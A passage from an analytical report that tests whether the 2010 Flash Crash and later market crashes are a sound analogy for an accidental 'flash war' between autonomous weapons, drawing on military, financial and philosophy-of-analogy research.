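Sceptics doubt the comparison partly because of how armed forces work. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the US research organization CNA, argues that common fears about military AI overlook the process around each weapon. Lewis writes that "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon" in the sense that people control each weapon's use through this process. Long before anyone fires, officials review the weapon's legality, engineers test it, and commanders set rules about when and where troops may use it.

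Lewis's main example is the international force in Afghanistan. Its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, saw that civilian deaths were undermining the mission and made protecting civilians a priority. Planners looked for alternatives to artillery and bombs, such as placing snipers in advance. Surveillance teams spent more time learning what daily life looked like, so that troops were less likely to mistake it for a threat. Over time, the force caused fewer civilian casualties. Lewis attributes much of this drop to making decisions earlier, which left soldiers with fewer to make under pressure. Planners could limit a risky autonomous function in the same way.

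The example shows that a military can improve its control over its own forces. It is weaker evidence about flash wars, because the insurgents had no autonomous weapons that could respond. Two militaries could each follow careful procedures and still field weapons that provoke each other, much as two Amazon booksellers' sensible pricing rules pushed each other's prices up. Making decisions earlier also leaves people less chance to step in at the last moment, as Petrov did when he doubted the computer and stopped a false alarm.

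Lewis himself sees a related danger in weapons that are out of contact. People constantly correct small misunderstandings by talking to each other, and such weapons give them less chance to do so. He says this could lead to unintended actions and escalation between states. An article in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, reports that a later CNA study judged uncrewed systems likely to cause escalation, though the article calls that study largely conceptual.

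### Commanders who want control

Commanders also have their own reasons to be careful. According to Lewis, they are unlikely to authorize a system whose effects they don't fully understand. In Iraq and Afghanistan, units often preferred familiar equipment to more capable new models, and some did without. Horowitz makes a similar argument about nuclear forces. Militaries want systems that work, and a system with serious safety flaws doesn't. Leaders also want to make the decision to escalate themselves.

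Brown, Gould and Hamilton agree with the sceptics that commanders will use advanced systems only if they trust them not to start a catastrophe. They see this as a reason to build safeguards, while the sceptics expect it to lead militaries to build them anyway.

This caution could prevent a flash war even if only one side had it, because a feedback loop needs automatic responses from both sides. If one side's weapons need human approval to respond, the exchange slows to human speed after the first attack. The cautious side may still suffer that attack, and its leaders may still go to war, but they would do so deliberately rather than by accident.

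It is less clear how far militaries can be relied on to be cautious. Troops can trust a machine too much as well as too little. In April 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and recommended shooting it down. The operator approved the shot despite having information that showed the target wasn't a missile, and the pilot died. Accidents are routine in militaries, even in training. Horowitz and Scharre also wrote in 2021 that militaries arguably treat safety as secondary when they fear falling behind a rival.

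In a 2026 article, Horowitz tries to reconcile the two tendencies by placing them at different times. When a technology is new, people often expect too much of it and stop looking for its errors. After some failures they may trust it less than it deserves, and with experience they learn what to expect of it. On this view the danger is greatest early on, if militaries deploy systems that are less reliable than people believe. Horowitz calls the model notional, and some technologies never attract the early enthusiasm.

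Horowitz also expects caution to vary between countries. A government that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to automate its forces in risky ways, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to. Horowitz admits that Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, is a large exception to the claim that states avoid nuclear weapons they can't fully control.

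### Automation that buys time

Automation can also give leaders more time in a crisis. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 of them to work out what their sensors show. If software does that job in 2 minutes, leaders have 28 minutes to decide instead of 20. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that better processing of surveillance data could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way. So although Scharre and Velez-Green warn of flash wars, they do not think all automation is dangerous.

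The benefit depends on software that reads the sensors correctly. Since there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from, developers would have to train it on simulated ones. The benefit also depends on the weapon. A missile's flight time sets a minimum delay, and faster analysis leaves more of that time for thinking. A cyberattack may do its damage almost at once and leave no time to think. Horowitz and colleagues also note that fast reactions might help when only one side has them and do harm when both do.

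Research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, described in The Forge, gives a further reason for doubt. In war games and surveys, military participants retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. Replacing pilots with machines might therefore make clashes less likely to grow. The Forge article draws the opposite conclusion, because commanders who aren't risking a pilot may take chances they would otherwise avoid. Both arguments are about people's decisions, so neither settles what happens when machines respond to each other.

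None of these reasons for doubt is a direct criticism of the comparison with the crash. Lewis examines the fears that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. Horowitz's 2026 article is mostly about nuclear forces. The 2021 paper by Horowitz and Scharre mentions financial markets, but as an example of algorithms interacting in complex ways, which supports the comparison. The objection to the analogy therefore has to come from arguments about the wider fear. If people and procedures stand between one side's attack and the other side's response, armed forces may lack whatever made the trading programs dangerous.

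### How to test the analogy

Governments have reasoned badly from analogies before. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that comparisons with earlier conflicts, above all the Korean War, influenced which options American officials chose when they decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam, and didn't just help them sell the decision to the public. Officials tended to choose comparisons for their surface similarities and to keep them even when somebody pointed out important differences. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued unsuccessfully in 1964 that Vietnam was not like Korea, because South Korea had faced an army sent across its border, while South Vietnam faced an insurgency and had a far less stable government.

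A dramatic crash that took minutes and was apparently caused by machines could appeal to officials for similarly superficial reasons. Khong's cases were comparisons between wars, though. They are a reason to check a comparison between a market and a war, but they don't show that it is wrong.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the features of two things being compared into known similarities, known differences and points that are still open. One of her examples compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only the balls have colors. Other features of the balls may or may not carry over to the molecules, and these open points make the comparison useful because they suggest what to investigate next.

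Hesse also required that the similarities be causally connected to the predicted result and that no known difference remove an essential cause, so counting similarities isn't enough. Paul Bartha developed this approach in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He says a person arguing from analogy must first explain how the shared features led to the result in the familiar case. There must then be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it. An argument that meets these conditions is plausible enough to take seriously, but it may still be wrong.

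Applying this test to the crash makes some obvious points less important. Unlike trades, weapons kill people, which matters greatly for how bad a flash war would be but little for whether one would start. The similarity in speed supports the warning only if speed helped cause the crash, for example by letting programs react to each other before people could add new offers to buy. Having a person approve each response is an important difference, because that person could break the loop.

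The table sorts the main features in Hesse's way.

| Feature | US markets in 2010 | Opposing armed forces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Programs reacted in thousandths of a second | Some weapons and cyber defenses can react faster than people | Similar |
| Secrecy | Firms hid their programs from competitors | Militaries hide their software from enemies | Similar |
| Practice | Programs met every working day | Weapons rarely meet before a crisis | Different |
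| Link between the sides | Shared prices and order books | Each side's sensors, and perhaps little else | Open |
| Human approval | None for most individual orders | Often required, but perhaps a formality under pressure | Open |
| Leaving | Traders could withdraw and be safer | A side that stops may be exposed | Different |
| Power to stop everyone | The exchange had it | Nobody has it | Different |

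Some of the differences count against the sceptics, because war looks more dangerous than the market in the opportunity to practice and the ability to leave. The warning depends mostly on the two open points. If opposing weapons aren't closely linked, or if people really do decide on each response, fast and secret systems can still cause accidents, but those accidents won't set off a chain of automatic replies.

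The proposal for an automatic pause depends instead on the last row. The Chicago exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini because it ran the only market for that contract. War has no such authority, and by Bartha's test this is a serious problem for the plan, because that authority made a market-wide pause possible. A treaty would have to create a substitute before the market's experience with pauses could count as evidence that a pause would work in war.

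## Did interacting algorithms cause the crash?

A 2011 draft of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues cites a survey from late June 2010 in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the turmoil. Writers who warn of a flash war also mostly assume that automated trading caused the crash. But the crash is a much weaker precedent for a war started by interacting weapons if a clumsy sale or a fraud caused it, rather than interacting programs.

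### The official account

The regulators' final report attributed the crash first to a large sale in a nervous market and second to the interaction of trading programs. As the mutual fund's program sold E-minis, high-frequency traders bought some, building a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund for the remaining buyers. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume.

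High-frequency traders then began trading largely with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading because the firms rapidly passed the same contracts to one another.

Passing a contract back and forth doesn't by itself add to the selling, since every trade has a buyer. It mattered because the fund's program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so 27,000 extra trades would have led it to sell about 2,400 more contracts. This is the clearest case in the official account of one program's activity driving another's. But that burst of trading came just before the low, so most of the selling it prompted would have come after prices had started to recover, and earlier bursts are more likely to have deepened the fall.

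For this loop to grow on its own, each contract the program sold would have had to cause more than 11 contracts of trading, because 9% of 11.1 is one. The trading records can't show whether it did. The program's 9% rule meant that total volume would be about 11 times its sales, or more while volume was rising, whatever caused the trading, and much of that trading would have happened anyway.

The fund's history suggests that the way it sold mattered a great deal. Within the previous year it had carried out a sale at least as large, using people as well as several programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May a single program sold 35,000 in 13 minutes. The market was not equally calm on the two days, so the comparison is rough.

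Large sales have also hit markets that had no high-frequency traders. Kyle and Obizhaeva study five very large sales that accompanied market crashes, including the fund's sale and one in October 1987 that the press attributed to the investor George Soros.

### Normal behavior in an abnormal market

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders had done anything unusual. Their data covered every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May and included the accounts on both sides, more than 15,000 in all. They identified intermediaries as accounts that traded regularly on the first three days but kept their holdings close to zero. They labeled the 16 busiest intermediaries "high-frequency traders" and the rest "market makers". Each account kept its label on 6 May, whatever it did that day.

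They then related each second's change in a group's holdings to the price change in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy when the price had just risen and sell when it had just fallen. Market makers tended to do the opposite within the same second, buying as the price fell. During the fall on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed significantly, but only one of the many coefficients for high-frequency traders did.

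The high-frequency traders stayed in the market. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume had more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual.

High-frequency traders can make a fall worse even without changing their behavior. They buy expecting to sell again soon, and on an ordinary day another buyer arrives within seconds or minutes. On 6 May, according to the 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, investors who were building up or hedging positions sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while investors on the other side bought only about 50,000. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000. Once they reached their limit, they switched from buying to selling, because they don't normally hold contracts for long.

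High-frequency traders sold only 2,000 contracts, compared with the fund's 35,000, but they sold as offers to buy were disappearing. In the last second before the trading pause, the price fell from 1,062 to 1,056, or 24 price steps.

High-frequency traders also tend to trade just before a price changes. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of the sales that filled waiting offers to buy. Their share was 55% just before the highest price buyers were offering dropped, and 15% just after. They sold to the last buyers at the old price, leaving slower traders to sell at the new one. Kirilenko and colleagues found much the same on 6 May.

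The 2011 draft concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse, and that they could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without trading very differently. The published version emphasizes that their behavior did not change, which is compatible with the draft's conclusion. The data have a large gap because they cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they can't show who withdrew offers to buy. The researchers also don't claim to have separated cause from effect, since prices and holdings influence each other within the same second.

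In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) built a simulation to test whether hot-potato trading could produce a crash. Two simulated high-frequency traders follow one rule. If the price has fallen at least two steps over the last two turns, they sell to every buyer at the highest bid, then offer to buy one step lower. They do the reverse when the price rises. A third trader, representing everyone else, trades at random. Each run represents about 17 minutes, and a price move of more than 5% in either direction within a minute counts as a crash. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, then repeated the runs with extra selling to represent the fund.

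| Chance that an ordinary trader acts next | Runs with a crash | Runs with a crash, extra selling added |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

In this model the absence of ordinary traders matters more than the big seller. Cutting their chance of acting from 80% to 60% raises the crash rate from zero to 45%, and the extra selling then adds only nine percentage points. The simulated firms can hold any number of contracts, whereas the real ones stopped at about 4,000. So the simulation shows that simple programs can drive a price down by themselves once other traders have left. It doesn't show that they did so on 6 May, and Aldrich and colleagues present this as only one possible explanation.

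### When the markets came apart

Arbitrage carried the selling from Chicago to New York. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the final report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) called the links between markets a major lesson of the day. Arbitrage also gives sellers in Chicago access to buyers in New York, because a trader can buy cheap E-minis and sell SPY, the index fund. If that trader stops, sellers in Chicago have to find buyers in Chicago alone.

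Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that the price link between the E-mini and SPY broke during the crash. They combined order-book data, sampled every 25 milliseconds, with records from Waddell & Reed, the mutual fund company behind the sale, and they call their evidence suggestive. They estimate that the link broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the low, and returned at about 2:53:33. The break therefore came too late to have started the E-mini's fall, but it could have deepened the last minute of it.

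The same pattern appears in individual shares. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that, for the 31 worst-hit companies in the S&P 500, prices for the same share differed unusually widely between exchanges seconds before it crashed. An article by the two researchers in INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This order fits their explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which some other disturbance, such as a burst of selling, first made prices differ between exchanges and then brought them down. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) found that how widely trading was scattered across exchanges helped explain the extreme price moves.

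It's unclear why arbitrage traders stopped. They had not lost contact with the markets. Using a record of every change to the E-mini's ten visible price levels and to Nasdaq's order book for SPY, Aldrich and colleagues found that SPY orders kept responding to E-mini price changes within 7 or 8 milliseconds right up to the pause. That response then disappeared until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes from 2:46:30, SPY traded above the E-mini, at times by the equivalent of five index points or more. A trader who could exploit a five-point gap would have made about $250 per E-mini contract. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the firms that usually made this trade had reached their position limits. These firms had been buying E-minis and selling SPY as prices fell, and the firms that guarantee their trades cap their holdings in each market, even when the two holdings offset each other.

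Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the data that traders were watching. At 2:42:46, near the start of the steepest fall, some SPY trades made away from the exchanges began to appear late in the public price feed. These trades made up almost a fifth of SPY's volume that day. They didn't have to be marked as late until the delay reached 90 seconds, so for three and a half minutes the feed jumped between current and outdated prices. SPY's reported price varied by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times that day, compared with at most once on each of the other 33 days they checked.

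Firms have good reason to program their algorithms to stop trading when prices jump like this. The late reports may equally have been a result of the rush, as firms fell behind on their paperwork. The paper does not settle the question.

Selling spread because the markets were tightly linked, but if Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the price then fell further because the markets had stopped responding to each other. That further fall doesn't fit well with a theory that attributes accidents to tight coupling.

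### A disputed warning sign

Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. If nearly everyone wants to sell, a market maker may reasonably suspect bad news and stop trading. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara tried to measure this danger in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011). They divided trading into batches of equal volume and estimated how much of each batch came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. If sellers drove 700 of 1,000 contracts and buyers 300, the imbalance is 400 out of 1,000, or 0.4. Their measure, VPIN, averages this imbalance over recent batches, usually 50.

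Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that VPIN, a measure of imbalance between buying and selling, had been abnormally high for hours before the crash. They argued that market makers traded against one-sided orders until losses drove them out, and that regulators watching VPIN might have had some warning.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN peaked only after the crash and predicted volatility poorly. Its limited predictive power came mainly from its mechanical connection with trading volume, which was already easy to observe. One weakness is that VPIN infers buying and selling pressure from price changes over short intervals, so it almost automatically counts a sharp fall in price as one-sided selling. Easley and colleagues replied that the critics had not calculated the measure properly, and the two sides never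 agreed.

Market makers may still have left because order flow was one-sided. But VPIN is not good evidence that this was the reason, and relying on a similar signal to warn of the next crash would be unwise.

### Navinder Sarao's orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with manipulating the market. The final report had not mentioned Sarao. The CFTC's complaint (2015) describes an automated "layering" program that placed several large sell orders at once. Sarao did not want anyone to accept these orders, so the program kept them a few steps above the best selling price and moved them as the market moved.

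The indictment from the Department of Justice (2015) says these orders created a false appearance of supply, which pushed prices down. Sarao could sell before the dip and buy back more cheaply. Placing orders intending to cancel them is called spoofing, and it is illegal in US futures markets whether or not it moves the price much.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, prosecutors said that Sarao ran the program continuously for the two hours before the crash on 6 May 2010, and that its orders totalled nearly $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In a civil order that followed, the CFTC (2016) found that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

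A trader could manipulate prices on the day of the crash without causing it, and the estimated effects are tiny. The finance professor Terrence Hendershott, the CFTC's expert witness, said in his declaration that the program was active during the crash, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. But he estimated its effect at about 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), according to the commentary *A Matter of Magnitudes*. That is roughly an eighth of the E-mini's smallest price step, whereas the fall before the pause was about 500 basis points.

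Aldrich and colleagues found an even smaller effect. They measured how the price moved in the five seconds after a change in the balance of waiting orders, using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, including the day of the crash. Adding 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh price levels, a typical set of Sarao's orders, moved the price by at most 0.0135 basis points. In a second model, which followed the effect for two minutes, it was also no more than about 0.02 basis points. When they excluded the day of the crash, the five-second effect was no longer statistically significant.

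Sarao's profits also suggest that he made his money by trading a huge number of contracts rather than by moving the market sharply. In *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, Peterson (2015) calculated Sarao's average gain per contract on eight days and found that it was usually less than one price step. On 6 May, Sarao made $879,018 on 62,077 contracts, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. That is about $14 per contract, a little over one step.

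These estimates all measure the average effect of such orders, mostly in markets that were working, and a market about to fail may react far more strongly. Before the crash, the order book was much more lopsided than usual, and Aldrich and colleagues say they can't rule out that some programs stopped trading because of this. But the book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May, when nothing of the kind happened. Even on 6 May, it was roughly balanced at the price levels nearest to the market, where the next trades take place.

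Sarao therefore probably contributed almost nothing to the crash, though there is a small chance that his orders helped to tip a market that was already failing. Even the prosecutors said only that he contributed to an imbalance, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

### Three mechanisms

The research describes three ways the market could have fallen this far: programs amplifying each other, buyers withdrawing, and deliberate deception. These mechanisms would look quite different between armed forces.

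The flash war warning depends on amplification, which took two forms on 6 May. High-frequency traders sold into a falling market, and the fund's program sold more as trading grew. Both probably made the crash worse, but no study shows that either could have caused it without the large sale and the shortage of buyers. The military counterpart is Velez-Green's pair of cyber defenses. The hot-potato episode suggests that each side's defense could behave exactly as it had in every test and still do harm, if the conditions that made its behavior safe no longer held.

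Withdrawal is the better-supported explanation, since the order book was almost empty at the low, but it is a poor analogy for war. When a trading program shuts down because its data look wrong, the market loses a buyer and the price falls further, whereas a weapon that shuts down for the same reason removes an attacker from the fight. The nearest military equivalent to losing a buyer is losing something that normally keeps a provocation from spreading, such as a duty officer who waits for a second report or a working line to the other side's headquarters. If jamming or overload removed these safeguards, a small incident could have large effects even if no weapon responded more strongly than before.

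The analogy applies easily to deception. Armed forces use decoys, feints and false radar signals, and Scharre has warned that an enemy could exploit a weapon's predictable reactions. Sarao's case suggests a less obvious danger, that someone may repeat a deception for months because it brings small gains and no disaster. The economists estimate that the market reacted little to his false orders, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows whether an autonomous weapon would react as little to a false radar signal.

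To divide the blame, researchers would need a record of every order placed and cancelled, and who placed it. Kirilenko and colleagues had the traders' identities but not the cancelled orders, while Aldrich and colleagues had the orders but not the identities. With both kinds of data, researchers could see whether offers to buy disappeared before or after prices fell, who had made them, and whether those traders were reacting to Sarao's orders. They would also need the trading programs to simulate the afternoon without the fund's sale, without Sarao, or with high-frequency traders willing to hold more.

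The two causes' shares of responsibility might not add up to 100%. Suppose a deeper market would have absorbed the fund's sale, and the thin market would have held if the fund had sold slowly. Removing either cause would then have prevented the crash, so each would be responsible for 100% of it.

Researchers had records timed to the second, and often to the millisecond, yet they still disagree about what caused the crash. They do not even agree on how the fund sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never used orders that traded immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. After a clash between autonomous weapons, each government would have only its own records and strong reasons to keep them secret. It might have to decide within hours whether the other side had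 meant to attack.

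## What other sudden market crashes show

Other crashes can help separate the causes that combined on 6 May 2010, because some lacked one or more of them. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost a huge sum through a faulty program that no rival had triggered. Sterling fell in 2016 in a market with no central exchange. In October 2025 cryptocurrencies collapsed across many trading platforms, and nobody could halt trading on all of them at once. Of the market cases, this is the closest to a conflict with no outside authority to stop it.

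### Two accidents inside one firm

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of unwanted orders to the exchanges in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traced the accident to a single server.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician forgot the eighth. The new software reused the on/off flag that had once started the old function, so when the market opened, the flag started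 that function on the eighth server. With no counter to stop it, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each order. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of these stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

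No other firm's program had to respond for this to happen, so Knight is a poor precedent for a flash war. If anything, feedback was missing, because one part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but that information never reached the part sending new ones. The military parallel is a single side's weapon going wrong, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

Knight's accident shows how people can fail as a circuit breaker. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old function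 too. They could have ended the accident at any moment by disconnecting, but Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

The fall in European share prices on 2 May 2022 began with a typing error. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this but let the other $189 billion through to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. According to Bloomberg's *Five-Minute ‘Flash Crash’ in Nordic Equity Markets Jolts Europe*, Stockholm's main share index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes and soon recovered most of the loss.

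The program's slow pace limited the damage, since less than 1% of the order had gone through when the trader stopped it. Even so, a national index fell 8%, which is a large move for $1.4 billion of sales spread across Europe. It was a public holiday in London and trading was thin, so other traders' reluctance to buy, or their own selling, probably caused much of the fall. Nasdaq, which runs the Nordic exchanges, let the trades stand, so anyone who had sold near the low kept the loss. Two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, as Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) reported. One failing, quoted in LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* (2024), was that the bank had no "hard block" to reject such an order.

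### Government bonds with no trigger

The market for US Treasury bonds, which are US government debt, is one of the largest and most liquid in the world. On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99% in the next five. Yields fall when prices rise, so this was a flash crash in reverse, with the price spiking by roughly 1.4%. A move of that size in a day is ordinary for most shares. For Treasury bonds, so large a swing and reversal in so short a time, with no obvious cause, had no precedent in recent history, according to a joint staff report by five agencies published by the U.S. Treasury (2015).

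The staffs looked for a trigger but found none. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but a surprise of that size would normally move the yield by only about 0.02 percentage points. No large trade or change in anyone's holdings explained what happened in those 12 minutes either.

They did find trading that resembled the hot-potato trading of 2010. Fast firms trading with their own money made up 73.5% of the trading in the ten-year bond as its price rose. Some of their programs bought aggressively, adding to existing positions, while others sold to them, and the firms' combined holdings hardly changed. Volume reached six to ten times its usual level even though waiting offers had shrunk to about a fifth of normal. For a while the banks offered almost no bonds for sale.

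This is the strongest case on record for interaction among programs as the main cause, but only because the staffs ruled out other explanations. They could not show that this one was right, and they called their findings preliminary.

The market also recovered unaided. The electronic platforms for the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers. Trading never stopped, prices moved without gaps, and the platforms that the staffs studied cancelled no trades. One likely reason is that the fast firms kept offering to buy and sell throughout. They cut the quantities but kept their buying and selling prices close together, whereas the E-mini's order book was almost empty when its price reached its low in 2010.

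### When the safeguards added to the confusion

By August 2015, US exchanges had protections designed after the 2010 crash. If the price of a share or fund moved too far from its recent average, trading in it stopped for at least five minutes. These halts had their first hard test on Monday 24 August, after Chinese shares fell more than 8%.

SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40, according to a summary of the SEC staff's research reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. More than a fifth of the companies in the index fell at least 10% at some point in the first 15 minutes. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products.

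*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), by two SEC economists, compares the funds that stopped trading with those that didn't. The quarter of funds whose trading volume had risen most, relative to earlier Mondays, were seven times as likely to stop as the quarter whose volume had risen least. The quarter whose waiting offers had shrunk most, on the same comparison, were five times as likely to stop as the quarter whose offers had shrunk least. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. The quarter that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to stop as the quarter that followed it least, probably because people who wanted to get out of US shares quickly sold whatever tracked the whole market. Heavy selling and a lack of buyers therefore both played a part, as in 2010.

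The halts seem to have made matters worse in some funds. After a halt, a fund could resume trading only within a set range of prices. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the SEC's staff found that on NYSE Arca, the exchange where most of the funds were listed, this range was too narrow to let prices return quickly to a sensible level, which may have caused further halts. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) highlights the staff's finding that 60% of the halts interrupted prices as they were rising from their lows.

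Delays in opening shares for trading explain at most part of the chaos. Many people say traders couldn't value the funds because many of the shares inside them weren't yet trading, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. But a large fund that holds only Nasdaq companies also fell well below the value of its shares, even though all of those shares had opened on time.

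The late openings disabled a bigger safeguard, which stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. That morning the official index used Friday's closing price for every New York share that had not opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. With current prices, the fall would have passed 7%. The safeguard relied on data that the emergency had made out of date. Any military pause that starts when a measure of escalation gets too high would have the same weakness, because sensors and reports fail most in battle.

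Exchanges cancelled far fewer trades than in 2010, and investors who had sold at absurd prices bore the loss. Reggie Browne, a fund trader at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Business Recorder that some badly mistaken prices "stood that shouldn't have stood".

### A currency with no central exchange

Currency trading has no equivalent of the Chicago exchange. Banks and other dealers trade with customers and with each other on many platforms or by private agreement, and no one is obliged to keep offering prices. Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar, most of it in under a minute. It recovered much of the loss within ten minutes.

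The selling in the pound's 2016 flash crash began in an orderly way. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* quotes the official inquiry as saying that traders exchanged £252 million on one platform in eight seconds, nearly all of it aggressive selling, and the pound slipped from $1.2600 to $1.2494. Then the buyers disappeared. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, by the Bank of England economists Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), estimates that orders of the size observed would normally move the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds was within that range, but the full fall was at least three times what the selling alone would explain.

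The inquiry, run by central banks through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found no single cause. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) identifies the main factors as the quiet hour, sales by firms protecting themselves against losses on options, stop-loss orders, and staff on duty who knew less about which trading programs suited such conditions. A typing error remains possible.

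The FCA later obtained records of about 30,000 private currency contracts from the minutes of the crash. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) uses them to examine why dealers stopped trading. A dealer who buys pounds from a customer normally passes the risk on by selling to another dealer. During the crash, trades between dealers fell from their usual 61% of the market to 2%, and dealers could pass on the risk from only 31% of their customers' trades. Each dealer who stopped trading made it riskier for the others to continue.

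Schroeder and colleagues used the same data to test the theory behind VPIN, the disputed warning sign from 2010. The theory holds that market makers leave because their customers know more than they do. The study found that the dealers were better informed than their customers. The evidence better fits the explanation that dealers left because they feared being stuck with unsold pounds.

The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) also measured a feedback loop. Dealers in private contracts take their prices from the open market, and when they can't trade, the open market loses business in turn. The paper found that this loop made the shortage of liquidity in the open market 12% worse. This is one of the few attempts to measure such a loop in any crash. The effect was modest, and most of the damage came from dealers withdrawing.

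An automatic halt may have made things worse here too. The Chicago exchange paused its sterling futures, and some dealers who used those futures to gauge the price apparently stopped making offers elsewhere. Noss and colleagues say it is hard to know how much weight to give this. Some support comes from November 2025, when a cooling fault at a data center shut the Chicago exchange's currency futures for about 11 hours. The gap between buying and selling prices for the euro against the dollar widened by a factor of three to eight, according to Swiss central bank figures reported by Stockopedia. But the fault also closed the main platform for trading that pair, so the missing futures prices were only part of the problem.

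Without a central exchange, people couldn't agree on how far the pound had fallen. Data providers' lows ranged from $1.12 to $1.06. A group of banks settled on a low more than 4% above some actual trades, according to *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*. The choice mattered for customers whose stop-loss orders had sold at the lower prices. Large financial institutions had no material losses. The retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, according to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*.

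### Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025

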